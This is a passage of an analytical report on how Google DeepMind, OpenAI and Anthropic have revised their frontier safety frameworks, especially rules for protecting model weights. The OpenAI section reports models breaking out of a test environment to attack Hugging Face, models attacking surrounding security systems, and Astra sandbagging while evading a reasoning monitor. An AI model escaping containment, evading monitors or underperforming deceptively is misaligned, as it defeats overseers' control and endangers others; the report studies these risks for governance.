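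He also objected that the security scale dealt mostly with staff access to the weights and neglected other defences, and that some staff could still access the weights on their own at every level below the top one. He noted that Anthropic had announced nearly a year earlier that it was introducing two-person control. His other complaints were that Google did not say whether "deployment" included use inside the company, and did not promise to publish test results or announce when a model reached a threshold.

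Version 2.0 of Google's framework recommended a RAND security level (SL) for each misuse threshold, which addressed the central complaint about version 1.0. It recommended SL2 for CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, a modest choice given that the first step above normal practice in version 1.0 had been comparable to SL3 or higher. Version 1.0 had not promised any level for those risks, however, so SL2 was not a reduction. Google also dropped its separate threshold for models that can acquire resources and run copies of themselves, explaining that SL2 would be adequate against misuse of such models.

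The other changes in version 2.0 made the framework less binding. Google wrote that a response plan "may involve" a pause, and that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

In version 3.0, Google replaced that sentence about rivals and the sentence about a pause with the acceptance rule, including the adequacy clause in almost its present form. Google introduced the conditions with "if, for example", so even the three ways of satisfying the security condition were not a complete list. It also added the manipulation threshold, at level 2, and extended its review of safeguards to large-scale internal use of models at the research thresholds. The extended review partly answered Stein-Perlman's question about internal deployment.

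Version 3.0 also changed what triggers the recommendations. In version 2.0, the acceleration threshold applied to a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, for instance to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 says only "has been used" and drops the numerical example. On a literal reading, Google now recommends level 3 for a model that has already accelerated research, so someone could steal the model during the acceleration, before the recommendation applies. Alert thresholds reduce this risk by giving earlier warning, but they do not remove it.

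When Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 3.0, it said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous governance. The new definitions may describe the harm better, but they are harder for outsiders to test. The old cyber threshold, for example, included an order-of-magnitude reduction in the cost of an attack, which an outsider could at least try to measure. Assessing "additional expected harm at severe scale" requires forecasting what attackers will do.

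Version 3.1 raised the recommended security level for the three misuse thresholds from 2 to 2+ and added preventing unauthorised modification to the aims of security. Google also deleted "for example" from the start of the acceptance conditions, so the three alternatives now read more like a complete list. It slightly widened the adequacy clause by adding that Google may base its assessment on "mitigations already in place". The phrase "will be required" moved from a footnote in version 3.0 to the main text.

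Google has only partly addressed Stein-Perlman's point about access to the weights. It associates preventing unilateral access with level 3, which it recommends for the acceleration threshold but not for CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. On disclosure, Google now publishes reports on its models, and it "aims" to inform governments if a model at a CCL poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. His main objection still applies to security, because Google now recommends specific levels, where it previously recommended none, but has not committed to reaching them.

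Google has also become less specific about who decides. Version 2.0 named three internal councils that might approve a response plan, among them the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 refer only to an "appropriate governance function". Version 3.1 adds a one-paragraph section on governance, but it does not name any body or officer. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls level 2+ an improvement but describes the governance section as "thin" and criticises the framework's continued reliance on internal judgment. The criticism matters most for the adequacy clause, where an internal judgment can replace the recommended level.

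### What Google has reported about its models

Google reports on each model separately. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes an assessment under version 3 that covered CBRN information, cybersecurity, AI research and manipulation. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the CCL itself, according to the model card as archived by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policies. Reaching an alert threshold requires Google to assess how close the model is to the CCL and prepare a response plan, but does not yet trigger the recommended security level.

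Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced at the end of September 2026, came closer to the thresholds. In the summary of its safety report, quoted in the blogger Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google writes that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" three of them: the cyber CCL, the CBRN CCL for biological information, and the TCL for stealth and situational awareness. Google says it has put mitigations in place in response.

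The word "approaching" leaves it unclear what security the framework recommends for Argon. The acceptance rule applies once an assessment indicates that a model "has reached" a CCL. If Google considers Argon near but below the two CCLs, the framework doesn't recommend any particular security for its weights. If Google is treating Argon as though it had reached them, the framework recommends level 2+, subject to the adequacy clause. Zvi takes the finding to mean that the model's capabilities have potentially crossed key thresholds, but the passage he quotes doesn't establish whether they have, and it doesn't give a security level.

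The mitigations chapter of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on training, safeguards while the model is running, monitoring after launch, control of the model's own behaviour, and trusted access. None of the headings is about protecting the weights, although Google could discuss this under one of them. The emphasis on deployment fits the framework, under which deployment safeguards go through a formal review before release but weight security does not.

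According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), Google will release Argon to trusted cyber defenders first, and will give them and its own internal teams a version without the cyber guardrails. If Google trains some of those guardrails into the ordinary model, a thief who obtained the weights of the unguarded version would not have to undo that training. Limiting access to a small group reduces misuse by customers but does not by itself protect the weights.

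Google DeepMind reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though it finds that some parts of the work are becoming automated with people still involved. By this assessment, Argon has not reached the acceleration threshold, so Google's recommendation of security level 3 does not yet apply to it.

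## OpenAI: required controls without a named attacker

In version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI writes that it "will require" a list of security practices for models past its High threshold, without specifying which attackers those practices should stop. This wording is firmer than Google's, but it gives outsiders less to measure the rules against. Google recommends security levels that each correspond to a class of attacker, and leaves itself free to settle for less. OpenAI published version 2 on 15 April 2025 and was still applying it when it released its first Critical model in September 2026.

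### What High and Critical trigger

OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability and sets two thresholds for each. A High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical capability creates a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent".

| Category | High, in brief | Critical, in brief | Protections at High |
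|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering process without people | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for external release; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use |
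| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research | Security controls |

For a Critical capability in any of the three categories, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 does not contain that standard.

At the High capability level, OpenAI requires security controls during development, whereas most of the other safeguards are needed only by deployment. The only stated consequence of lacking the controls is that OpenAI withholds deployment until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. If the controls were late for a model still in training, OpenAI would have broken its own rule, but the framework would not require it to stop training.

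Unlike Google, OpenAI has no clause that lets existing security substitute for the required controls. A marginal-risk clause does allow it to adjust its safeguards if a rival develops or releases a comparable model without similar protection. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on whether to accept any remaining risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but leadership can decide without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

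### The practices in Appendix C.3

The High security standard is a list of practices in Appendix C.3 of the framework. OpenAI sorts them into six families.

| Family | Main practices | What OpenAI leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling and risk management | Identify external and internal threats, map the routes to a model, review the results regularly | Which attackers to plan for |
| Defence in depth | Several barriers, including physical security, separate networks, isolated workloads and encryption | How many barriers must be independent |
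| Access management | Access according to job function and need, multi-factor authentication, managed devices, logs | How many people may have access |
| Secure development and supply chain | Code analysis, security reviews, control over changes, vetting of suppliers | How deep the vetting goes |
| Operational security | Round-the-clock monitoring and response, patching, simulated attacks | How well resourced the simulated attackers are |
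| Auditing and transparency | Outside audits, with public summaries of findings and key metrics | Which metrics, and how often |

OpenAI says the practices protect against "external and internal adversaries", which covers every possible thief from an amateur to a foreign intelligence service. The list commits OpenAI to comprehensive threat models, which may well distinguish between these attackers. But OpenAI doesn't commit to publishing those threat models, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is planning for a criminal gang or a state.

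The appendix never names model weights either. It covers access to models, systems and data in general, and most of its controls would also suit a bank or a hospital.

OpenAI also says its practices align with established standards, including NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that the draft SL5 standard is based on. Organisations choose controls from the catalogue according to their needs, so companies that align with it can have very different levels of protection.

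Suppose one developer gives 800 engineers access to its weights because their jobs involve training or running the model, while another redesigns those jobs so that only 20 people need access. Both limit access by job function, as C.3 requires, but the second is much better protected against a dishonest employee. RAND's experts argued about how many people should have access. Developers at RAND's SL2 and SL4 could probably both satisfy most of C.3.

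OpenAI also uses weaker verbs within the list. Access to models "must be strictly limited" but only "may require additional approvals", and changes to critical infrastructure "should" be approved by more than one person. RAND introduces approval by several people for sensitive operations at SL3, so readers would have learned a good deal about OpenAI's defences against insiders from a firmer verb here.

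### Requirements under an "Illustrative" heading

"We will require" sounds mandatory, but C.3 is part of an appendix titled "Illustrative safeguards, controls, and efficacy assessments", which OpenAI opens by warning against treating the safeguards as a definitive or comprehensive list. The table that refers to C.3 also puts the security requirements in a column of "guidelines".

OpenAI probably intends the practices in C.3 as requirements. In the parts of the appendix on misuse and misalignment, it gives examples that it "could consider", but it uses different wording for security. Every item could still be compulsory despite the warning about the list, since OpenAI may just want room to add more.

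The word "illustrative" is harder to reconcile with this reading, because the title applies it to controls as well as safeguards. If OpenAI dropped one of the practices, critics could cite "will require" against it, and OpenAI could cite the title in its defense. Moving C.3 into the main text, under a heading such as "Requirements", would end the ambiguity without changing the practices.

### The case for general wording

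There are good reasons to keep a public list of security practices general. A detailed account of a company's defences would date quickly and help an attacker plan. Auditors already know how to check for familiar practices such as access reviews and patching, but there is no accepted test of whether a company could withstand a particular intelligence service. RAND's experts disagreed fundamentally about what that would take, so a developer that named such an attacker might be making a claim it could not support.

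Most of these reasons justify leaving out the tools, but not the attacker. Knowing that OpenAI aims to keep its weights safe from organised criminals would hardly help a thief, and Google already names the attackers it has in mind for Security Level 2+. The difficulty of testing is a better reason for not naming the attacker, but it applies mainly to state attackers.

C.3 is worded so generally that readers cannot judge the level of security it requires. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI uses multi-factor authentication and has staff on call at night, but not whether its defences are strong enough for a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, because C.3 does not define how strong they must be.

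### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI gives more detail about weights in a separate document, which it wrote to explain how it meets new laws on frontier AI. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The security chapter of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has four groups of measures:

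- For unreleased weights, OpenAI uses encryption in storage and in transit, continuous monitoring, and access controls such as approval by several people and detailed logs. It also controls and inspects the physical sites.
- Only authorised staff can reach model parameters through a software interface, and OpenAI limits the rate of access.
- Against insiders, it screens and trains employees and contractors and monitors for unusual activity. Models run in sandboxes that restrict outgoing traffic by default.
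- To check its defences, it uses simulated attacks, vulnerability scans and outside audits.

These measures address weight theft much more directly than C.3 does. Several, including the restricted interface and insider monitoring, resemble parts of RAND's SL3. OpenAI does not claim to have reached SL3 or any other level, and it does not name an attacker here either. It calls the list "non-exhaustive" and the measures "appropriate".

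The document also mostly describes what OpenAI does now, and describing a practice does not oblige the company to continue it. OpenAI partly makes up for this by committing to keep the document up to date and to publish material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days. If the company stopped requiring several people to approve access to weights, outsiders might therefore learn of it from the change log, provided OpenAI considered the change material.

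The document applies the same security chapter to every tier, so it does not link stronger security to greater capability. Its highest tier for cyber offence repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word, but OpenAI does not repeat the instruction to halt development.

### The halt clause

The clause on Critical capabilities is the most drastic rule in the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI put off deciding what security measures it would require. When version 2 came out, Stein-Perlman noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

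Read literally, the clause lets development resume once OpenAI has *specified* a standard, even if OpenAI has not met it. Another passage narrows this gap by requiring safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risks during development. The clause also sets no minimum content for the standard and does not require OpenAI to publish it or get outside approval, so an internal document could be enough.

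The original framework of December 2023 also limited development and deployment by level of risk, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. It had four thresholds: Low, Medium, High and Critical. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the revision, describes Critical as the point at which the developer should stop training the model and ideally roll it back. In version 2, OpenAI kept the halt and added a condition for ending it. It dropped the Low and Medium thresholds because they had played no practical part in its work.

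OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again "before reaching such a level with any model". It did not promise to do so, but its assumption that it would have time explains why it could leave the Critical standard blank.

### Astra, August to September 2026

The halt clause was first tested in practice in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI models being tested broke out of an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general later sued OpenAI over its security and monitoring of such tests (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Astra, a different OpenAI model, took no part in the attack, but the question soon arose of whether it had reached Critical capability.

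On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests. It said it was introducing stricter controls, including isolated test environments, restricted network access, and "enhanced model weight protections and encryption". It also paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements, but allowed those that did to continue.

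On 18 August, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company reported that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements for its research. It gave three examples:

- stronger sandboxes for any code that a model writes
- network controls designed so that one compromised workload cannot reach the internet by itself
- continuous testing of the boundaries between systems, together with fewer standing access privileges

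Some Astra training and evaluation met the new requirements. Many other Astra workloads remained on hold, as did OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

OpenAI wrote in the same post that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was already in progress. In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before a model reached the Critical threshold. That forecast had failed or was about to, because a model had probably reached the threshold and the update was unfinished.

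OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. It disclosed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), explaining that the new safety and security requirements were now in place. It also declared that Astra met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and used them to take control of the underlying computer.

On 3 September, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the steps the company took to secure internal work on Astra, including stricter isolation, encryption of checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it.

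### Whether OpenAI specified a Critical security standard

None of OpenAI's posts of 7 August, 18 August, 1 September and 3 September contains anything the company calls a Critical security standard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes further protections, but it appeared on the day of release, after development had resumed. No standard published before the restart has been found.

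This does not show that OpenAI broke its rule. The clause requires the company to specify a standard but not to publish it, and OpenAI reported on 18 August that it had defined stronger requirements. Those requirements may have been all or part of the missing standard. Only dated internal documents from OpenAI could show whether it had specified controls it considered sufficient for Critical before each piece of work went ahead.

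It is also unclear when the clause first applied. If the halt begins when OpenAI determines that a model *is* Critical, it began on about 1 September, after the new requirements were in place. If a strong suspicion is enough, it began on 7 August, when OpenAI was still introducing the stricter controls and paused only the work that fell short of them. The framework gives some support for the earlier date, because it requires additional safeguards for models "forecasted to reach" Critical as well as for those that have reached it, but the halt clause itself does not mention forecasts.

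OpenAI has disclosed only general information about how it protects Astra's weights. The system card describes "encryption and enhanced access controls" for checkpoints. C.3 already includes encryption and strictly limited access at High, so this description doesn't show how much stronger the protection became at Critical. "Enhanced" might mean that OpenAI removed a few people's access or redesigned the whole system.

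OpenAI also seems to have been more concerned with dangers other than theft. *Path to Astra* identifies two routes to severe cyber harm: malicious people using the model, and the model taking unauthorised actions. A thief would presumably count as a malicious user, but the protections OpenAI describes against such users are trained refusals, automated classifiers and action against suspicious accounts. None of these would reliably stop someone running a stolen copy.

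OpenAI published test results for these other dangers. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that tempted the models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this 56% of the time and Astra never did. The post has no comparable result for weight security, such as how long a hired team tried to steal a checkpoint and how far it got.

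The controls on the model itself may still help against theft. A sandbox that keeps Astra off the internet also blocks one way for a hacker or the model to send its weights out. Monitoring is a less certain defence. According to OpenAI's system card, when testers told Astra to underperform on a set of questions and hide the fact, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test did not involve copying weights, and OpenAI had instructed the model to evade detection, but the result gives some reason to doubt that monitors would reliably catch a capable model trying to hide a theft.

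### The unfinished rewrite

OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by mid-November 2026, so version 2 and its Appendix C.3 remain the current text. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework to codify new practices. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power, though OpenAI called that standard "aspirational".

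OpenAI still uses the Critical threshold. On 5 November it gave selected customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which it designed to find software weaknesses and test how attackers could use them. It rated the model Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The framework forbids further development of a Critical model until a standard exists, so OpenAI presumably believes it has specified one.

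*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, is OpenAI's newest account of its practices. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. It also says the responsible approach is to train frontier models without live internet access, and that it has disconnected entire computing clusters to do this. As a test, it regularly has its strongest models try to break out.

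Cutting off a cluster is more specific than anything in C.3 and resembles one element of RAND's SL5. It would make copying weights during training much harder for an outside hacker, but would do less against an employee who can enter the building with a storage device. OpenAI presents the measure as a way to contain models. The company describes it in a blog post, so it could abandon the measure without amending the Preparedness Framework.

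## Anthropic: from a required standard to company plans and industry recommendations

Until February 2026, Anthropic's published rule on weight security was firmer than Google's or OpenAI's. It required the company to stop if a model passed a dangerous threshold and the company could not meet a defined security standard. Anthropic has since replaced that rule with a promise to keep its existing protections, public goals for improving them, and recommendations for stronger security across the industry. The main document is its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, appears to be current.

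### The stopping rule in versions 1.0 to 2.2

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and listed the controls that each level required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. Although Anthropic called this requirement implicit, outside readers treated it as a commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from an AI governance research organisation, describes the early policy as committing Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not implement adequate protections before the next level.

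Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept the pledge but changed the standard behind it. "ASL" now meant a set of safeguards that a model needed once it reached a given capability threshold. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company also replaced the detailed technical measures for ASL-3 with an overall security standard and requirements for showing that it had met that standard. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap describes the security goal as being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". This is a performance requirement in ISO and IEC's sense.

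The phrase "most attackers" excluded some attackers, and version 2.0 clarified which ones. Version 2.1, in March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and treated ASL-3 as insufficient for such models.

The policy also required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The company could no longer rely on tests chosen in advance. Staff compiled one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, and the company gathered internal criticism and outside expert advice on both.

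Version 1.0's requirements were precise enough that Anthropic could tell when it had broken them. When it introduced version 2.0, Anthropic admitted in its policy updates that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. Version 2.0 extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

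The old rule did well on four of the five questions for assessing a clause. It had a firm verb with the company as its subject, a defined trigger, a security goal and a serious consequence. It was weak on the fifth question, who could change the rule, because Anthropic could redefine the standard shortly before having to meet it.

### The insider exclusion of May 2025

On 14 May 2025, in what it called "a minor revision", Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude more types of insider from the scope of the ASL-3 Security Standard. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign state, willingly or under pressure. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as sophisticated insiders acting on their own.

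Days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model to need ASL-3 protections. Evaluators had found that the model might help novices build biological weapons, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

The timing matters because the earlier footnote would have required Anthropic to hold back Opus 4 if it could not show that its security would withstand a highly skilled employee. The new footnote removed that obstacle. It is unknown whether Anthropic could have met the old standard. In its changelog, the company does not mention any difficulty in doing so and justifies the change entirely in terms of risk.

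For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic reasoned that the danger comes from many people having access to an unguarded model. That is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many requests, than through theft of the weights. It added that few employees might be able to steal them, so employees do not change the risk much.

Anthropic may well be right about which route is more likely. But an employee who steals the weights can post them online, which also gives many people a model whose safeguards they can remove. Having few possible thieves therefore makes the harm less likely but does not reduce its size.

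Anthropic's other argument concerned a threshold called AI R&D-4, for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The company was mostly worried that such a model might sabotage its developer from within, which could happen without anyone stealing it. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a thief would still gain the model's research ability. That is presumably part of why Google recommends security level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI research.

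RAND includes insiders with significant access among the attackers that SL3 should stop. A system could therefore meet the revised ASL-3 standard and still miss the goal of SL3. The similar numbering is a coincidence, so a reader who took ASL-3 to mean SL3 would have overestimated what Anthropic required of itself.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) made the security standard easier to meet than it had been in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025). Both versions open with the same pledge "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, so someone who read only the summary would not have noticed the change.

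### Planned controls and the missing ASL-4 definition

Narrowing the standard did not necessarily mean removing any defences against employees. In October 2024, Anthropic had published a plan of the security controls it intended for ASL-3, many of which it said were already in place. Several were directly about the weights and the people near them:

- No one would keep permanent, highly privileged access to the weights. Employees would get temporary access with the fewest permissions needed, after giving a justification, using a hardware authentication device and obtaining a colleague's approval.
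- Researchers would work through tools that did not give them direct access to the weights.
- Company computers would run only approved software.
- Security staff would plant decoys, including fake model weights, to expose intruders.
- Outside teams would simulate sophisticated attacks, including by insiders and through compromised software suppliers.
- Specialists would sweep the offices for surveillance devices.

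Much of this resembles RAND's benchmark for SL3, but Anthropic labelled the descriptions "non-binding". After version 2.2, Anthropic no longer had to show that these controls together would stop a sophisticated insider, though it could still keep all of them.

Press criticism that month focused on another change. In 2023, Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and Obsolete reported that the company had released Opus 4 without doing so. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete objected that the original promise had also covered warning-sign evaluations to show when a model was nearing those thresholds.

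Anthropic had disclosed the change, but not prominently. In the changelog for version 2.1, it said it had decided against keeping the commitment because defining each level in advance "would add unnecessary complexity". The shorter summary on its updates page mentions the new commitment but not the one it replaced. Obsolete asked what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. That question applies at least as well to the insider footnote, which changed the standard for a model about to be released.

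### Version 3: a company column and an industry column

Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It did so mainly because of competition, since a developer that paused alone might only let less careful rivals set the pace. The new policy centres on a table that lists, for each capability threshold, what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The security content of version 3.4 is as follows.

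| Threshold, in brief | Anthropic's plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons: significantly helps people with basic technical training | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Argue convincingly that theft will not make individuals and small teams significantly more dangerous; take precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons: replaces scarce, world-leading specialists | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use | Extend the argument to well-resourced groups and to stolen or modified weights; security probably "roughly in line with RAND SL4" |
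| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic results later | Report on the models, the monitoring and the risk | Argue that the models will not do so, probably with the help of internal restrictions, code review and monitoring; no RAND level |
| Automated research: fully automates or dramatically accelerates the work of top research teams | Complete "moonshot" security research; record and analyse all critical AI development activity | Extend the argument to teams backed by leading states and to insiders with the highest access; security probably at about SL4 |

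SL4 appears only in the industry column, where each entry begins "A frontier developer should". Anthropic states in the introduction that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Under the five questions, SL4 is therefore a recommended measure. Anthropic says only that the level "would likely" be appropriate, and for novel weapons, whether it is appropriate depends on how capable the strongest plausible attackers are.

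Google also recommends level 4 for automating AI research. It puts its own obligations and its advice to others in the same rule, so readers have to find the adequacy clause to learn that the level is optional. Anthropic lists its own plans and its industry recommendations in separate columns, which makes it much easier to tell them apart and to see how far they differ. For novel biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend protections of the kind it already has, but it recommends security at about SL4 for the industry.

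Anthropic's recommendation for automated research may be too low to achieve its purpose. Anthropic wants developers to show that theft will not help even teams backed by "top-tier states" to cause a catastrophe. But SL4 covers only the standard operations of such states, and a model that could automate AI research might well attract a top-priority operation. Anthropic allows organisations under a credible industry-wide safety regime not to treat one another as threats, but this would help only if the regime included the most capable attackers.

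Anthropic recommends that, at the automated research threshold, developers should be able to restrict every employee and contractor, "up to and including the company's CEO". This is notable after the change of May 2025, but it doesn't contradict the footnote, because the advice is for much more capable models than the ones ASL-3 was designed for. It shows that Anthropic thinks it will eventually need to defend against its most privileged insiders, though it has not promised to achieve this.

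### The ASL-3 floor

Anthropic's firmest security promise in the column for company plans is that it "will maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections. Under this promise, Anthropic may change the details as long as the measures remain at least as robust.

Anthropic describes the protections against misuse in some detail. They include classifiers (programs that screen conversations for dangerous content) that are at least as robust as the first ones it deployed for ASL-3. For security, it refers only to "a number of noteworthy security controls" and links to its 2025 announcement. An outsider who reads only the policy therefore learns that the security will not get worse, but not how good it is.

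Anthropic has also changed what it promises. In the Roadmap, it says its protections will stay as rigorous as they are today, but that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". If new hacking tools, perhaps powered by AI, let ordinary criminals defeat defences that used to stop them, the old standard would have required Anthropic to restore protection against most attackers or stop. Under the new floor, it could leave the same controls in place without breaking its promise. Anthropic hopes and expects that the controls will remain sufficient, but does not commit to ensuring that they do.

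No rule requires Anthropic to stop development if it breaks its promise to maintain equally robust security measures, although it does promise to delay development in some situations that depend on its competitors. Another clause weakens the promise further by letting Anthropic either keep to the protections described in its Risk Reports or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. If Anthropic weakened a security control, critics could cite the promise, and the company could reply that it had reported the change. The promise is definite, but it falls short of a mandatory measure because breaking it has no consequence beyond disclosure.

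### Risk Reports

Anthropic binds itself more clearly on reporting than on security. Every three to six months, it will publish a Risk Report that covers all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks related to misalignment or automated research. If it publicly releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it will publish a separate analysis.

For each model, Anthropic has to document its security measures and discuss how well they work. It also has to discuss whether the model has crossed one of the thresholds in the table, whether the company meets the matching industry recommendation, and why the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anyone can check whether a report appeared on time and covered these subjects.

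However, Anthropic only has to explain its security, not reach a particular level. If a Risk Report showed that its security was well below SL4 for a model that needed SL4, the company could publish the finding and proceed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. If the case for proceeding depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

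Anthropic may redact the public version of the report for reasons including public safety and trade secrets. Since July 2026 it has had to disclose each redaction, and it shares the unredacted text with at least 200 employees. The security section would show whether Anthropic has stayed at or above the ASL-3 floor, but it is also an obvious place for redactions, so the public may learn least about it.

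### The Roadmap and its security goals

The policy also requires Anthropic to maintain and update a Frontier Safety Roadmap, but the roadmap's targets are "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Anthropic grades these targets publicly and may revise them, though it will "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious simply because it cannot meet them.

The Roadmap's updates of 19 October 2026 and Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of old targets, give the following position on security.

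| Goal | Target date | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Leveling up across the board": complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open; Anthropic had just added goals for the physical security of data centres and for platform security |
| "Eyes on everything": keep central records of critical AI development activity and have AI search them for threats | 1 January 2027 | Open |
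| Moonshot: prototype a research environment under extreme security and list the components it needs | 15 May 2026, later 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Moonshot: prove that outputs come from a particular set of weights | 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved" in full |

The levelling-up goal is the most relevant to ordinary theft. Anthropic introduces it by saying that security depends on the weakest link, so the company has to get many small things right. By that logic, "a strong majority" is an awkward target, because a company could complete 45 of 50 improvements and meet the goal while leaving open the route a thief uses.

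The first moonshot project explores protections similar to RAND's SL5, with isolated networks and a few limited remote connections. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed the project's first phase to speed up the levelling-up work. It also wrote that, after early discussions, it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible in the next one to two years. By October it sounded more optimistic. It had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, begun putting some of the controls on its list into production, and planned to run models for users or staff in isolated environments "in the near future".

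The other project addresses tampering more than theft. Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether an output came from a specific set of weights, which would make it easier to catch an attacker who secretly altered a model. While developing it, the company began digitally signing all its internal token traffic, the text fragments that pass between its systems. The signatures have already exposed one rare and harmless fault.

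The work is useful, and Anthropic reports it candidly, including the postponement and the neglected physical controls. But the goals commit the company only to research. Anthropic could complete a moonshot by finding that a protection is too expensive, and the policy would not require it to adopt that protection or an equivalent.

### Arguments over the rewrite

The strongest criticism is that Anthropic broke its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi credits the company for announcing the change before it had to act on the old promises. But he argues that people had relied on those promises, and that breaking them makes future cooperation harder among laboratories and with governments. He says many outside observers who follow the company closely also believe it broke its commitments.

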